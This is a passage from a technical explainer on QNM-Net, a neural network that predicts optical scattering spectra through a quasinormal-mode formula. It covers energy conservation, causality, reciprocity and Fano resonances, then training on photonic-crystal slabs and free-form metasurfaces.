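This leaves the k's, which state how strongly incoming light excites each mode. A network could predict them separately, but then, as with the EPFL formula, it could predict a structure that gives out more light than it receives. Lilja and colleagues instead use an expansion from Benzaouia, Joannopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-normal mode theory of the scattering matrix*, which calculates the k's from the other quantities. For a structure with N ports and P modes, and with the delays written for e^(iωt), it is

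S(ω) = e^(−iωτ) [C + D(iω − iΩ)⁻¹M⁻¹D†C] e^(−iωτ)

Ω has the complex mode frequencies ω̃ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal of (iω − iΩ)⁻¹ lists the resonance peaks. D has one column for each mode, containing that mode's amplitudes at the N ports. D† is D with its rows and columns swapped and every entry replaced by its complex conjugate.

C is the background, the scattering that changes only slowly with frequency. Benzaouia and colleagues show that it comes from modes that decay very fast, not from a separate physical mechanism. The peaks of these modes are so broad that they look nearly flat beneath the sharp ones. A sheet that lets all light through corresponds to a mode at zero frequency with an infinite decay rate.

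The diagonal matrix τ contains one delay for each port, equal to the time light takes to travel between the port and the structure. A delay of τ multiplies a wave by e^(−iωτ). The delays need their own factors because a sum over resonances can't easily reproduce them. The theorem behind such sums requires a function to stay bounded at very large complex frequencies, as *Impact of mode completeness on the accuracy of the coupling theory* (2026) sets out, but a delay factor grows without limit in half of the complex plane.

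QNM-Net predicts C, τ, the mode frequencies and the port amplitudes, apart from any that its designer fixes in advance. It never predicts M, a P by P matrix that the computer calculates from the modes:

M_nl = d_n†d_l / (iω̃_l − iω̃_n*)

Here d_n is the column of D for mode n, the star means complex conjugate, and the frequencies contain only the radiative decay rates. Suppose modes n and l ring down together, each starting with amplitude 1. Apart from a minus sign, the diagonal entries of M give the energy each mode would radiate alone, and the off-diagonal entries give the energy added or removed by interference between their outgoing waves.

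Multiplying all the amplitudes of one mode by the same factor leaves S(ω) unchanged, because M⁻¹ cancels the factor. So d = (1, 1) and d = (5, 5) describe the same mode, which radiates equally and in phase to both sides.

### Conserving energy with only a few modes

A structure has infinitely many modes, and any formula a computer can use must leave most of them out. In the exact theory, each mode contributes a fixed amount, calculated from its own field, and the contributions conserve energy only when all the modes are included.

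Alpeggiani, Parappurath and colleagues (2017), in *Quasinormal-mode expansion of the scattering matrix*, tried to reduce the imbalance by requiring light to travel equally well in both directions between any two ports, then adjusting one number for each mode to conserve energy as nearly as possible. In general there are more conditions than numbers to adjust, so energy is conserved only approximately. The method worked very well for a silicon sheet with round holes when they included 33 modes, but it can be badly wrong with fewer. When Benzaouia and colleagues applied it to a lossless patterned surface with four ports, using six modes, the outgoing light carried about 150% of the incoming power at some frequencies. In a two-port example with ten modes, the reflected and transmitted light added up to between about 60% and 140% of the incoming power. Benzaouia and colleagues also mention another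 version of the expansion that is visibly inaccurate even with 301 modes.

A small calculation shows how M prevents this. A lossless structure in front of a perfect mirror has only one port, so it must reflect 100% of the light. In this example, the background is C = −1, and the structure has two modes with the same decay rate γ and frequencies γ apart. If the modes were independent, each would add 2γ/(i(ω − ω₀) + γ) to S. Halfway between the two frequencies, these terms would add up to 3.2, so S would be −1 + 3.2 = 2.2, and the structure would reflect 484% of the light.

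Adding modes separately like this causes little error when they are far apart in frequency. *Port Reconfigurable Phase-Change Optical Resonator* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does so for a slab with resonances at 1.70 and 2.33 terahertz, whose decay rates are at most a tenth of the gap between them. But the two modes in front of the mirror overlap, and their radiation interferes. With both port amplitudes set to 1, the diagonal entries of M are −0.5/γ and the others are −(0.4 + 0.2i)/γ and −(0.4 − 0.2i)/γ. Inverting M changes the numerators of the two peaks inside the bracket. Before multiplication by C, they are (−2 + 4i)γ and (−2 − 4i)γ, instead of the −2γ each mode would have on its own. Halfway between the peaks, their contributions are 4i and −4i, which cancel, so S = −1 and the reflectance is 100%.

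So a mode's contribution isn't fixed. It changes whenever another mode joins the sum, by the amount needed to keep the total energy right.

The general proof is short. Energy conservation in a lossless structure means S†S = I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The delay factors only change phases, and C conserves energy by itself, so it is enough to check the factor in between:

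F = I + DG⁻¹M⁻¹D†, with G = iω − iΩ

Writing out the entries of M shows that its definition is the same as the statement

MG + G†M = −D†D

Multiplying out F†F gives I, the resonance term DG⁻¹M⁻¹D†, the dagger of that term, and a product of the two with D†D in the middle. Substituting −(MG + G†M) for D†D splits this product into minus the resonance term and minus its dagger, so everything cancels except I. The argument doesn't depend on the number of modes or on whether their frequencies are correct, so even an untrained QNM-Net conserves energy when it describes a lossless structure.

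Benzaouia and colleagues instead calculated the modes of a known structure and used the expansion to avoid simulating it at every frequency. For the two-port surface, calculating ten modes took about 10 minutes, at about 60 seconds each, whereas simulating 600 frequencies directly took nearly 17 hours, at about 100 seconds each. QNM-Net also avoids calculating the modes by learning to predict them from spectra.

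### Causality and reciprocity

Causality depends on the sign of γ. If a very short pulse of light strikes the structure at time zero, a mode should start ringing then and fade away afterwards. Breaking this fading signal up into frequencies gives

∫₀^∞ e^(iω̃t) e^(−iωt) dt = 1/(iω − iω̃)

which is the resonance peak in the expansion. The integral has a finite value only if γ is positive. With a negative γ, the same peak corresponds to a signal that exists only before time zero, so the mode would ring before the pulse arrived and stop when it did. QNM-Net rules this out by passing the predicted decay rate through a function whose output is always positive.

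Positive decay rates ensure that the resonances are causal, but not that the other factors are. With e^(iωt), a negative delay in τ would send light out too early, and Benzaouia and colleagues use causality to show that the delays must be positive. A background that varies with frequency must also respond only after the light arrives.

The expansion doesn't guarantee reciprocity. In a reciprocal structure, light passes from port 1 to port 2 with the same coefficient as from port 2 to port 1, so S₁₂ = S₂₁. Ordinary transparent materials are reciprocal, while magnetised ones may not be. For example, a single lossless mode with C = −I and d = (1, i) radiates equally to both sides but a quarter of a cycle apart. At resonance, the formula gives S₁₂ = −i and S₂₁ = i. All the light passes through in either direction, but the two directions differ in phase by half a cycle, which can't happen in an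 ordinary sheet.

Reciprocity requires each mode to absorb light from the ports in the same proportions as it radiates to them. In symbols, for a symmetric C,

M⁻¹D†C = ΛDᵀ

where Dᵀ is D with rows and columns exchanged, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one free number for each mode. The left side contains the k's, and the right side contains the radiated amplitudes. For a lossless structure with two ports, breaking this condition spoils only the phases, since energy conservation already forces equal transmittance in both directions. With more ports the transmittances can differ too.

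Benzaouia and colleagues take D from a simulation of the modes and adjust it slightly until the condition holds exactly. Without the adjustment, |S_pq − S_qp|² reached 0.3 in their four-port example. The expansion in QNM-Net doesn't include this step. It isn't necessary for the perforated sheets, because a mirror-symmetric sheet has only modes with d = (1, 1) or (1, −1), and with a single such mode S(ω) is symmetric. Where the network predicts D freely, it has to learn reciprocity from the simulated examples.

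### One mode and two ports

The perforated sheets are simple enough to work out by hand. The Chalmers team describes them with a single even mode, d = (1, 1), and a background that depends on one angle, α:

C₁₁ = C₂₂ = i sin α × e^(iα)

C₁₂ = C₂₁ = cos α × e^(iα)

The background transmits all light at α = 0 and reflects all of it at α = 90°. With cos α = 0.8 and sin α = 0.6, the entries are 0.8 and 0.6i apart from the common phase, the same as for the lossless sheet that transmits 64% of the light and reflects 36%. The next step is to add a resonance to this background.

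With one lossless mode, M is a single number. The top of the fraction is d†d = 1 + 1 = 2 and the bottom is iω̃ − iω̃* = −2γ, so M = −1/γ. Let δ = ω − ω₀ be the distance from resonance. The factor F becomes

F = I − γ/(γ + iδ) × [1 1; 1 1]

where the last matrix has a 1 in all four places.

The calculation is easiest when light hits both sides of the sheet at once. Because the sheet is symmetric, equal waves that arrive in step, written (1, 1), leave as equal waves in step. Equal waves that arrive half a cycle apart, written (1, −1), leave as equal waves half a cycle apart. The sheet therefore multiplies each pattern by a single number.

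For the pattern (1, −1), the background gives (i sin α − cos α)e^(iα) = −1. The two waves drive the even mode in opposite directions, so it doesn't respond and the value stays at −1.

For (1, 1), the background gives (i sin α + cos α)e^(iα) = e^(2iα). The mode multiplies this by

1 − 2γ/(γ + iδ) = −(γ − iδ)/(γ + iδ) = −e^(−2iθ), where θ = arctan(δ/γ)

and the number is −e^(2i(α − θ)). It always has magnitude 1, as energy conservation requires. As the frequency passes through the resonance, θ goes from −90° to 90°, so the phase of the outgoing light makes one full turn.

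Light of strength 1 on side 1 alone is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), because the waves on side 2 cancel. On side 2, the outgoing wave is half the number for (1, 1) minus half the number for (1, −1):

S₂₁ = ½[1 − e^(2i(α − θ))]

Its squared magnitude is the transmittance,

T = sin²(α − arctan(δ/γ))

and the reflectance is the same expression with a cosine. The equal port delays affect only phases. Without the arctangent, the formula reads

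T = (δ cos α − γ sin α)² / (δ² + γ²)

which gives these values for the example:

| Distance from resonance, δ | Transmittance | Reflectance |
|---|---|---|
| Far below | 64% | 36% |
| −10γ | 73% | 27% |
| −1.33γ | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.75γ | 0% | 100% |
| 10γ | 54% | 46% |
| Far above | 64% | 36% |

Transmission falls to zero at δ/γ = tan α = 0.75, where the light from the mode exactly cancels the light that passes straight through. On the other side of the resonance the two reinforce each other, and the sheet becomes fully transparent at δ/γ = −1/tan α = −1.33. This lopsided shape is a Fano resonance. The transmittance goes from 100% to zero over about two decay rates. Neither extreme lies at the mode's own frequency, so reading that frequency off the lowest point of the curve would give an error of 0.75γ.

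Meng and colleagues derive the same result from coupled-mode theory for a slab with direct transmission t and direct reflection r. Their transmittance for an even mode is (tδ + rγ)²/(δ² + γ²), which matches the formula above when t = 0.8 and r = −0.6.

### When the material absorbs light

Suppose the mode also loses energy as heat. M still contains only the radiative rate, so M = −1/γ_r, but the resonance peak now contains the total rate γ = γ_r + γ_nr. The mode multiplies the pattern (1, 1) by

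1 − 2γ_r/(γ + iδ)

One minus its squared magnitude is the absorbed fraction, 4γ_rγ_nr/(γ² + δ²). The pattern (1, −1) doesn't excite the mode and loses nothing. Light from one side carries half its power in each pattern, so the sheet absorbs

A = 2γ_rγ_nr / ((γ_r + γ_nr)² + δ²)

The sheet absorbs the most light, one half, at resonance when γ_r = γ_nr. It then transmits 25% and reflects 25%, whatever the value of α. If the absorption rate is a quarter of the radiative rate, the sheet absorbs 32% at resonance. More absorbing material doesn't always increase absorption, because a mode that loses its energy too quickly never builds up.

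The limit applies to one mode in a mirror-symmetric sheet lit from one side. Two equal beams in step, one on each side, put all their power into the pattern (1, 1), and the sheet can absorb all of it. A mirror at the back also makes full absorption possible, because it leaves only one port. Meng and colleagues simulated a perforated silicon slab on vanadium dioxide, a material that turns metallic when heated. The metallic vanadium dioxide acted as the mirror, and absorption came close to 100%. When the vanadium dioxide was insulating, the device transmitted up to 92%.

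Another way past the limit is to make the structure asymmetric, so that the mode radiates mostly to one side. A mode that sends 80% of its radiation to the top can absorb up to 80% of the light that comes from the top. Zhou, Zhen and colleagues (2016), in *Perfect Single-Sided Radiation and Absorption without Mirrors*, confirm an earlier result that, for light arriving head-on, the ratio between the two sides can be at most (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the strength of the background reflection. If r = 0.6, the maximum ratio is 4 to 1, which gives the 80% in the example. The bound is looser for slanted light and a suitably asymmetric shape, and they simulated designs with ratios above 10,000 to 1.

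With a single mode, the formula never predicts more light going out than coming in. With several modes in an absorbing material, this is no longer guaranteed, because the proof above requires the same decay rates in M and in the resonance peaks. For example, if the lower of the two modes in front of a mirror also absorbs light at a rate of 0.5γ and the numerators stay the same, the formula gives a reflectance of 251% at a frequency γ above the midpoint.

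The example is extreme because its two modes overlap strongly and only one absorbs. If both absorbed at the same rate, the reflectance could not exceed 100%. But the example shows that QNM-Net strictly guarantees energy conservation only for lossless structures and a few special absorbing ones. Benzaouia and colleagues present their treatment of absorption as an approximation for modes that decay slowly compared with their frequency. They found it accurate in their tests, even for some modes that absorbed much faster than they radiated.

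### Structures that suit the formula

The expansion applies to linear structures that don't change with time. It doesn't cover light so intense that it alters the material, or a device that switches while the light is passing through.

It also relies on the modes being able to reproduce the scattered light. The review *Normalization, orthogonality, and completeness of quasinormal modes of open systems* covers this property, called completeness. According to Alpeggiani and colleagues, completeness has been proved inside layered materials and spheres with sharp enough edges, and they assume it holds for other shapes.

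In practice the number of modes matters more. Wu and Lalanne needed three for a tiny silver cube on a gold surface and seven for a silicon box, but they describe cases that need more than a few. Many modes crowd together near a natural resonance of the material itself. In structures that barely resonate, the light depends on many broad modes far from the frequencies of interest. For these they recommend calculating only the main modes and filling in the smooth remainder from a few ordinary simulations. C serves a similar purpose in QNM-Net, which is why the Chalmers team can describe a perforated sheet with one mode, though over a much narrower range of frequencies than Alpeggiani and colleagues, who used 33.

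The set of ports must also stay the same over the whole range. When the wavelength is short enough compared with the spacing of the holes, light starts to leave at new angles, and each new angle is a new port. S(ω) then has a kind of kink that no sum of resonance peaks reproduces exactly, so Benzaouia and colleagues kept their examples below the frequency where new ports appear.

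## Building and training the network for a photonic-crystal slab

Lilja and colleagues first demonstrated QNM-Net on the perforated sheets, called photonic-crystal slabs. These suit the method well because a single resonance dominates the spectrum between 170 and 210 terahertz, and the slab's symmetry and transparency determine most of the formula before training starts. The researchers divided the network into submodels, one for each part of the formula, and restricted each as tightly as their knowledge of the slab allowed.

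### From the design to a list of features

The input consists of the slab's thickness, h, and four numbers, r₁ to r₄, that describe the holes. These five numbers can describe only patterns that look the same after a quarter turn, which is why two ports are enough.

The five numbers first enter the feature extractor, an ordinary neural network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. It contains most of the adjustable weights. Its output is a list of numbers called features, written φ, which have no assigned physical meaning. The other submodels use the same features and are much smaller, with only a single layer each. The mode's frequency, for example, is a weighted sum:

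ω₁ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b

A weighted sum can only represent linear relationships, so the feature extractor has to learn nearly all of the mapping from shapes to resonances.

Lilja and colleagues also gave the extractor a linear skip connection, a path that bypasses the non-linear layers, to make training faster and more reliable. They cite the liquid-crystal network of Xu and colleagues for the idea. The connection may help because some trends are nearly linear. For instance, a thicker slab usually resonates at a lower frequency. The skip connection can learn this trend early, while the non-linear layers learn the deviations from it.

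### The background

With two ports, the background matrix C has four complex entries, or eight real numbers. Three properties of the slab reduce these to an angle and a common phase.

The material is reciprocal, so C₁₂ = C₂₁. The slab looks the same from both sides, so C₁₁ = C₂₂. It also absorbs nothing, which means that C†C = I. Written out for the two remaining entries, this last condition is

|C₁₁|² + |C₁₂|² = 1

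C₁₁*C₁₂ + C₁₂*C₁₁ = 0

The first line means that the reflected and transmitted power add up to 100%. The second means that the two waves are a quarter of a cycle apart (unless one of them is zero). So one entry must be i sin α and the other cos α, apart from a shared phase. Lilja and colleagues set this phase to α, which gives the matrix from the worked example of one mode and two ports. The port delay can supply any other shared phase at a given frequency.

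A real background changes slowly across the band, so α has to change too. The background submodel predicts α at 170 and 210 terahertz and interpolates linearly between the two values. If they are 0.5 and 0.7 radians, then α is 0.6 radians at 190 terahertz.

Using a straight line for α can fail because adding π to α leaves C unchanged. If the correct values at the two ends of the band are 0.5 and 0.7, a network that predicts 0.5 and 0.7 + π still gets both ends exactly right. In the middle, though, α is 0.6 + π/2 instead of 0.6, and the background transmits 32% of the light instead of 68%. A background that is accurate at the edges of the band and badly wrong at the centre is a sign of this mistake. An error that bends gently across the band would suggest that α needs a curve instead of a line.

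### The mode and the delay

In the general network, each mode has a frequency, a radiative and a non-radiative decay rate, and a complex amplitude at each port. For the slab, prior knowledge fixes most of these. Mirror symmetry allows only even modes, with port amplitudes d = (1, 1), and odd ones, with d = (1, −1). The resonance in the simulated spectra is even, so the team fixed d at (1, 1). The material absorbs nothing, so they set γ_nr to zero. The mode submodel therefore predicts only the frequency ω₁ and the radiative decay rate γ.

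A weighted sum can be positive or negative, so the sum for γ must also pass through an always-positive function to keep the mode causal. One such function is ln(1 + eˣ), which turns −3 into 0.05 and 3 into 3.05.

The last submodel predicts the delay τ between the slab and the ports. Because of the mirror symmetry, one value serves both sides.

Lilja and colleagues describe a positivity constraint for the decay rate but not for the delay τ, which must meet a different condition. When equal waves arrive in phase on both sides, the background and the ports together give the outgoing light the phase 2α − 2ωτ, so if α rises with frequency, it cancels part of the delay. A rise of 0.5 radians across the band is equivalent to 2 femtoseconds, so τ must be at least that long. Otherwise the formula, applied to all frequencies, would imply that light leaves before it arrives. Light travels 0.6 micrometres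 in 2 femtoseconds, so placing the ports a micrometre or more from the slab would make the delay long enough in this example.

### Five numbers in place of a spectrum

With these constraints, the matrix formula for the physics layer shrinks to two short expressions:

S₁₁ = S₂₂ = −½ e^(−2iωτ) [1 + e^(2i(α − θ))]

S₂₁ = S₁₂ = ½ e^(−2iωτ) [1 − e^(2i(α − θ))]

where θ = arctan((ω − ω₁)/γ). The network supplies five real numbers for each design: α at 170 terahertz, α at 210 terahertz, ω₁, γ and τ. The formula turns them into a complete spectrum.

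An ordinary network without any of this knowledge would have to predict four complex entries at each of 200 frequencies, or 1,600 real numbers. Each piece of prior knowledge reduces the total:

| Prior knowledge | Constraint | Real numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,600 |
| Reciprocity | S₁₂ = S₂₁ | 1,200 |
| Mirror symmetry | S₁₁ = S₂₂ | 800 |
| No absorption | S†S = I | 400 |
| One even mode on a smooth background | The two expressions above | 5 |

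The first three constraints apply at each frequency separately. The last one connects the frequencies and reduces the 400 numbers to five.

An example shows why this should reduce the amount of training data needed. Two similar designs have modes with a decay rate of 0.5 terahertz and frequencies of 185 and 187 terahertz, in slabs whose background transmits everything. Each slab transmits no light at its own resonance. A design halfway between them should have its resonance at about 186 terahertz, and averaging the two sets of physics parameters gives that value. Averaging the two spectra instead gives two shallower dips, at about 185 and 187 terahertz, and a transmittance of 64% at 186 terahertz, where the correct value is zero. Neural networks don't simply average their training examples, but an ordinary one needs examples close enough together to learn that the dip moves, whereas QNM-Net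 has a number for the dip's position from the start.

### Simulating the training data

Lilja and colleagues generated 10,000 random slab designs and calculated S(ω) for each at 200 equally spaced frequencies, about 0.2 terahertz apart. They used the finite-element method, a type of full-wave simulation that approximates the field in each small cell, or element, with a simple function. This turns Maxwell's equations into a large set of linear equations. The method solves for one frequency at a time, so the dataset required two million solutions.

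Because the pattern repeats, each solution takes much less computation. Svärdsby explains that in a periodic structure the field in one cell matches the field in the next, apart from a change of phase or a loss of strength. When light arrives head-on at a slab, the phase is also the same, so solving for a single cell is enough.

The size of the elements limits the accuracy. Small elements everywhere would take too much memory, so Svärdsby's thesis includes a method that solves the problem on a coarse mesh, estimates the error in every element and then divides only those with the largest errors. Whatever the method, a surrogate learns the remaining simulation errors along with the physics.

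The Chalmers team split the designs 80/20 into training and validation sets in five different ways and averaged the validation errors. With a single split, a network might do well because the validation designs happened to be easy, a risk that is greater when there are few designs. The team also recorded the lowest and highest of the five errors.

### Training through the formula

Training minimises the S-MSE, which has the formula

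S-MSE = 1/(N_S N_ω) × Σ |S_ij(ω_k, predicted) − S_ij(ω_k, simulated)|²

For the slab, there are N_S = 4 matrix entries and N_ω = 200 frequencies, so each design contributes 800 complex differences.

To train through the physics layer, the computer needs to know how S(ω) responds to each physics parameter. Differentiating the expression for S₂₁ gives the answer. If δ = ω − ω₁ is the distance from resonance, the size of the response is:

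- 1 for a change in α, at every frequency
- γ/(δ² + γ²) for a change in ω₁
- |δ|/(δ² + γ²) for a change in γ
- 2ω|S₂₁| for a change in τ

Information about the mode's frequency is therefore concentrated at the resonance. Information about its decay rate γ comes from the sides of the resonance, since the response to γ is zero at the centre and largest at a distance γ from it. The background affects the whole band.

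Suppose the correct frequency is 190.0 terahertz, the network predicts 190.2, and everything else is right. For a mode with a decay rate of 1 terahertz, adding up the squared differences across the 40-terahertz band gives an S-MSE of about 0.039Δ², where Δ is the frequency error in terahertz. At Δ = 0.2, the S-MSE is 0.0016 and its slope is 0.016 per terahertz. If one weight in the sum for ω₁ multiplies a feature with the value 0.5, raising that weight slightly raises ω₁ by half as much, so the slope of the S-MSE with respect to the weight is 0.008. Because this slope is positive, training lowers the weight. The same calculation continues backwards through the feature extractor.

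Training in small steps can also settle on a wrong solution, such as a wrong value for the delay τ. At 190 terahertz, increasing τ by 2.63 femtoseconds shifts the phase of the outgoing light by exactly one cycle, which changes nothing. At 170 and 210 terahertz, the phase is then wrong by 38 degrees in opposite directions. Even if α compensates as far as it can, the S-MSE is still about 0.04. Training can get stuck there because any small change in τ makes the fit worse. A researcher would notice that the error stopped falling far too early, and could avoid the problem by starting τ near the travel time calculated from the positions of the ports.

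### How much data the network needed

After training on only 20% of the dataset, the network reproduced the simulated spectra closely. A typical S-MSE on the separate test set was about 0.0002, so a predicted entry was off by about 0.014. If the whole error came from misplacing a mode with a decay rate of 1 terahertz, the mode would be off by 0.07 terahertz.

The network reached a more modest target, an S-MSE below 0.001, with far less data. It used 160 training designs, or 2% of the dataset. That is a very thin sample of the possible slabs, since even a regular grid with just three values for each of the five design numbers would contain 243 designs.

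For comparison, the team trained three standard fully connected networks of different sizes, which predict S(ω) without a physics layer. These needed about ten times as much data and ten times as many trainable parameters as QNM-Net to reach a similar error. Lilja and colleagues report that the four networks have about 14,000, 34,000, 220,000 and 2.3 million parameters. The one with 220,000 is a standard network, and the tenfold difference implies that QNM-Net is one of the two smallest.

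The time saved could be considerable. Chalmers University of Technology says each simulation takes ten minutes to an hour. At that rate, simulating 160 designs one after another takes between 27 hours and a week, while ten times as many take from 11 days to more than two months. Simulating the validation designs takes additional time.

It isn't clear which part of the physics is responsible for the gain. Lilja and colleagues compared a network with all the constraints to networks with none, and report no test of individual constraints. Some of the gain may come from symmetry and energy conservation alone. Svärdsby notes that machine-learning researchers often build known symmetries into a network, or convey them by adding transformed copies of the training examples, without using any formula for resonances.

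An experiment could separate these effects. At each frequency, two phases fully describe a lossless, mirror-symmetric slab, one for equal waves that arrive at its two sides in step and one for equal waves that arrive half a cycle apart. A network that predicts these 400 phases would respect symmetry and conserve energy, but would have no resonances built in. If it needed almost as little data as QNM-Net, the theory of quasinormal modes would deserve less of the credit for QNM-Net's low data requirement. Another test would be to remove one constraint at a time, for example by letting the network predict the port amplitudes instead of fixing them at (1, 1). The skip connection also needs testing, because it could help a standard network too.

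### When an assumption is wrong

A constraint reduces the amount of training data the network needs only if the slabs obey it. If they don't, training can't correct the mistake, and the error stops falling no matter how many designs the researcher adds.

The assumption of a single even mode is the easiest to break, since a thicker slab or a different hole can bring a second resonance into the band. If the network misses a mode with a decay rate of 0.5 terahertz, the S-MSE for that design is about 0.04, about 200 times the typical value. But if this happens in only 1% of designs, the average rises by 0.0004. A researcher should therefore look at how the errors vary between designs, as the Chalmers team did with their test set, and plot the worst cases.

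The simulated spectra can also reveal extra modes before training. For a lossless, mirror-symmetric slab, S₁₁ + S₂₁ and S₁₁ − S₂₁ both have magnitude 1 at every frequency. The phase of the sum makes one full turn at each even mode, and the phase of the difference makes one at each odd mode. In the slab formula, the difference is −e^(−2iωτ), a pure delay, so a rapid turn in the phase of the simulated difference means that the formula lacks an odd mode. Adding one requires only two more outputs, a frequency and a decay rate. Because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, the off-diagonal entries of M are zero and the two modes don't interfere.

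The case is harder when one even mode leaves at the top of the band while another enters at the bottom. In a network with a single mode, ω₁ then has to change by almost 40 terahertz between two nearly identical designs. The network's output changes smoothly with the design, so it will probably place the mode somewhere in between, where neither slab has one. Large errors would cluster around these designs.

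Very narrow resonances cause the opposite problem because they have little effect on the S-MSE. Missing a mode with a decay rate of 0.01 terahertz adds only about 0.0008 to the S-MSE on average, so a network could leave it out and still meet the target of 0.001. The mode may also fall between two sampled frequencies and barely appear in the data. Lilja and colleagues suggest training on directly calculated modes when resonances are too sharp for an ordinary frequency scan.

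Absorption is easy to detect because the simulated reflectance and transmittance no longer add up to 100%. If a slab absorbs 10% of the light at every frequency, a formula that allows no absorption can't get the S-MSE below 0.0013, even with perfect training.

A wrongly assumed mirror symmetry is harder to notice. Placing the slab on glass makes its two sides different, but a lossless slab still reflects the same fraction of light from both, so the difference appears only in the phases of the reflected light. Suppose the slab reflects 36% of the light, and the phases of S₁₁ and S₂₂ are 0.5 radians apart. The formula requires the two entries to be equal, so its best prediction for both is their average, and the S-MSE can't fall below 0.011, about 50 times the typical error for the Chalmers slabs. Comparing S₁₁ with S₂₂ in a few simulations before training would reveal the problem.

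## Adapting the network when less is known about the structure

Few optical structures are as simple as a lossless, symmetric slab with one resonance. Lilja and colleagues therefore also tested QNM-Net on free-form metasurfaces, whose repeating cell can have any shape that fits on a 100-by-100 grid of black and white pixels. As far as they know, nobody had combined a resonance-based physics layer with free-form designs before. They kept the same formula but had to drop most of the constraints that had reduced a slab's spectrum to five numbers.

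### The cells and their simulations

*Evaluation of machine learning techniques for conditional generative adversarial networks* (Gahlmann and Tassin, 2025) describes the data, roughly 80,000 cells with simulated spectra. Each pixel shows whether etching removes the top layer at that point. A program starts from random noise, then fills small holes and erases small islands, working up to larger ones, because current lithography can't produce such fine details.

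An earlier set of about 40,000 cells gives an idea of what these surfaces are made of. For that set, *Deep neural networks for the prediction of the optical properties* (Gahlmann and Tassin, 2022) simulated a patterned silicon layer 500 nanometres thick, on top of 300 nanometres of silica and a silicon substrate. Each spectrum was calculated at 41 frequencies, compared with 200 for the slabs.

The table shows how the new structures changed the network.

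| | Photonic-crystal slab | Free-form metasurface |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 numbers | 10,000 pixels |
| Ports | 2 | 4 |
| Simulated part of S(ω) | All of it | 2 of 4 columns |
| Absorption | None | Some |
| Feature extractor | Fully connected network | DenseNet |
| Background | Predicted angle | Fixed at C = −I |
| Modes | 1 | 20 |
| Port amplitudes | Fixed at (1, 1) | Predicted |
| Port delays | Predicted | Fixed |

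### An image network for the pixels

A fully connected network is poorly suited to images. Every unit in its first layer needs a weight for each of the 10,000 pixels, so a layer of 1,000 units would have ten million weights. The network would also have to learn the effect of a narrow gap separately for each part of the cell.

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and calculates a weighted sum at each position, so the same few weights can detect a gap anywhere. The Chalmers team used a version called DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, not just the previous one. This keeps fine details available to the later layers.

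Gahlmann and Tassin had already compared the options for ordinary networks that predict S(ω) directly, training each on 50,000 cells. DenseNets had lower validation errors than plain convolutional networks. Adding shifted copies of the cells to the training data helped even more. The pattern repeats endlessly in both directions, so shifting it by a few pixels gives a different picture of the same surface with the same spectrum. One simulation can supply up to 10,000 such pictures. Rotating the cell by 90 degrees also works if the researcher swaps the polarisations to match.

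These copies are also a form of prior knowledge, and they can be used without a physics layer. A comparison between QNM-Net and an ordinary network is fair only if both get the same copies.

### Four ports and half a matrix

An irregular pattern affects the two polarisations differently and can turn one into the other, so the metasurface needs four ports. Ports 1 and 2 are the two polarisations above the surface, and ports 3 and 4 are the two below it. The substrate makes the two sides different, so the modes are no longer even or odd, and the network has to predict how strongly each mode radiates to every port.

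Small networks predict 11 numbers for each mode: a frequency, two decay rates, and the real and imaginary parts of four port amplitudes. That makes 220 numbers for all 20 modes. The simulations cover only light from above, which gives eight complex entries of the scattering matrix at each frequency. If the newer set has 41 frequencies like the earlier one, an ordinary network would have to predict 656 real numbers for each cell. The physics layer would then shorten the output by a factor of three, whereas for the slabs it replaced 1,600 numbers with five.

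The formula produces all 16 entries because the same port amplitudes appear in every column. But training never compares the last two columns, which describe light from below, with a simulation, and they can be wrong even when the first two are perfect. Suppose the fixed delay at the lower ports is off by an eighth of a cycle at some frequency. The network can compensate by shifting the phases of all its mode amplitudes at those ports, which corrects the predictions for light from above. For light from below, the same shift adds to the error, so the transmitted wave is a quarter of a cycle off.

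Checking reciprocity would reveal this error, because silicon and silica transmit equally in both directions, so S₁₃ must equal S₃₁. The main article doesn't mention a constraint that enforces reciprocity for the metasurface, and free port amplitudes don't guarantee it. The condition Benzaouia and colleagues derived amounts to 80 equations for 20 modes and four ports. Because the matrix M links all the modes, a network can't satisfy these equations by fixing a few outputs in advance.

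A researcher could also use the same knowledge without running another simulation. The existing simulations contain the four transmission coefficients from top to bottom, and by reciprocity these are also the coefficients from bottom to top, so the researcher could add them to the training targets. Only the four entries for reflection from below would then remain unchecked.

Absorption also weakens a guarantee. When overlapping modes absorb at different rates, the formula can predict more outgoing light than incoming light. For light entering port 1, the absorbed fraction is

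A₁ = 1 − |S₁₁|² − |S₂₁|² − |S₃₁|² − |S₄₁|²

and a negative value at any frequency marks an impossible prediction. The same test applies to port 2.

### A background made of modes

The slab spectra had one resonance on a smooth background, but the metasurface spectra have no background clearly separate from the resonances. Lilja and colleagues therefore set C = −I, a common choice in expansions of this kind. Without any modes, the formula then describes a perfect mirror that reverses the sign of the wave. All transmission has to come from the modes, so some of them must be broad enough to act as a background.

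A symmetric two-port sheet shows how this works. With C = −I and one lossless even mode, the transmittance is

T = γ² / (γ² + δ²)

where γ is the decay rate and δ is the distance from the mode's frequency. A mode with a decay rate of 400 terahertz, centred 300 terahertz away from the middle of a 40-terahertz band, transmits 67% of the light at the nearer edge, 64% in the middle and 61% at the farther edge. In a plot, this looks like a gentle slope and not like a resonance.

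This choice makes the formula less reliable when the material absorbs, because the formula's treatment of absorption suits slowly decaying modes, and the background modes decay fast. Benzaouia and colleagues still got accurate results when their absorbing examples included fairly broad modes, but they calculated those modes from the structure. A network that learns the modes from spectra is less constrained, so it can more easily get them wrong.

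### Choosing the number of modes

The network has a fixed number of modes, although the number of resonances in the band varies from cell to cell. Lilja and colleagues judged from a few simulated spectra that 20 modes would be enough. If a cell needs fewer, training can push the extra modes outside the sampled band, where they barely affect the prediction.

Moving a narrow surplus mode's frequency far outside the band effectively switches the mode off. In the two-port example, a mode with a decay rate of 1 terahertz, placed 50 terahertz beyond the edge of the band, changes the entries of S(ω) by at most 0.02. Setting a mode's port amplitudes close to zero doesn't switch it off, because M⁻¹ cancels their overall size.

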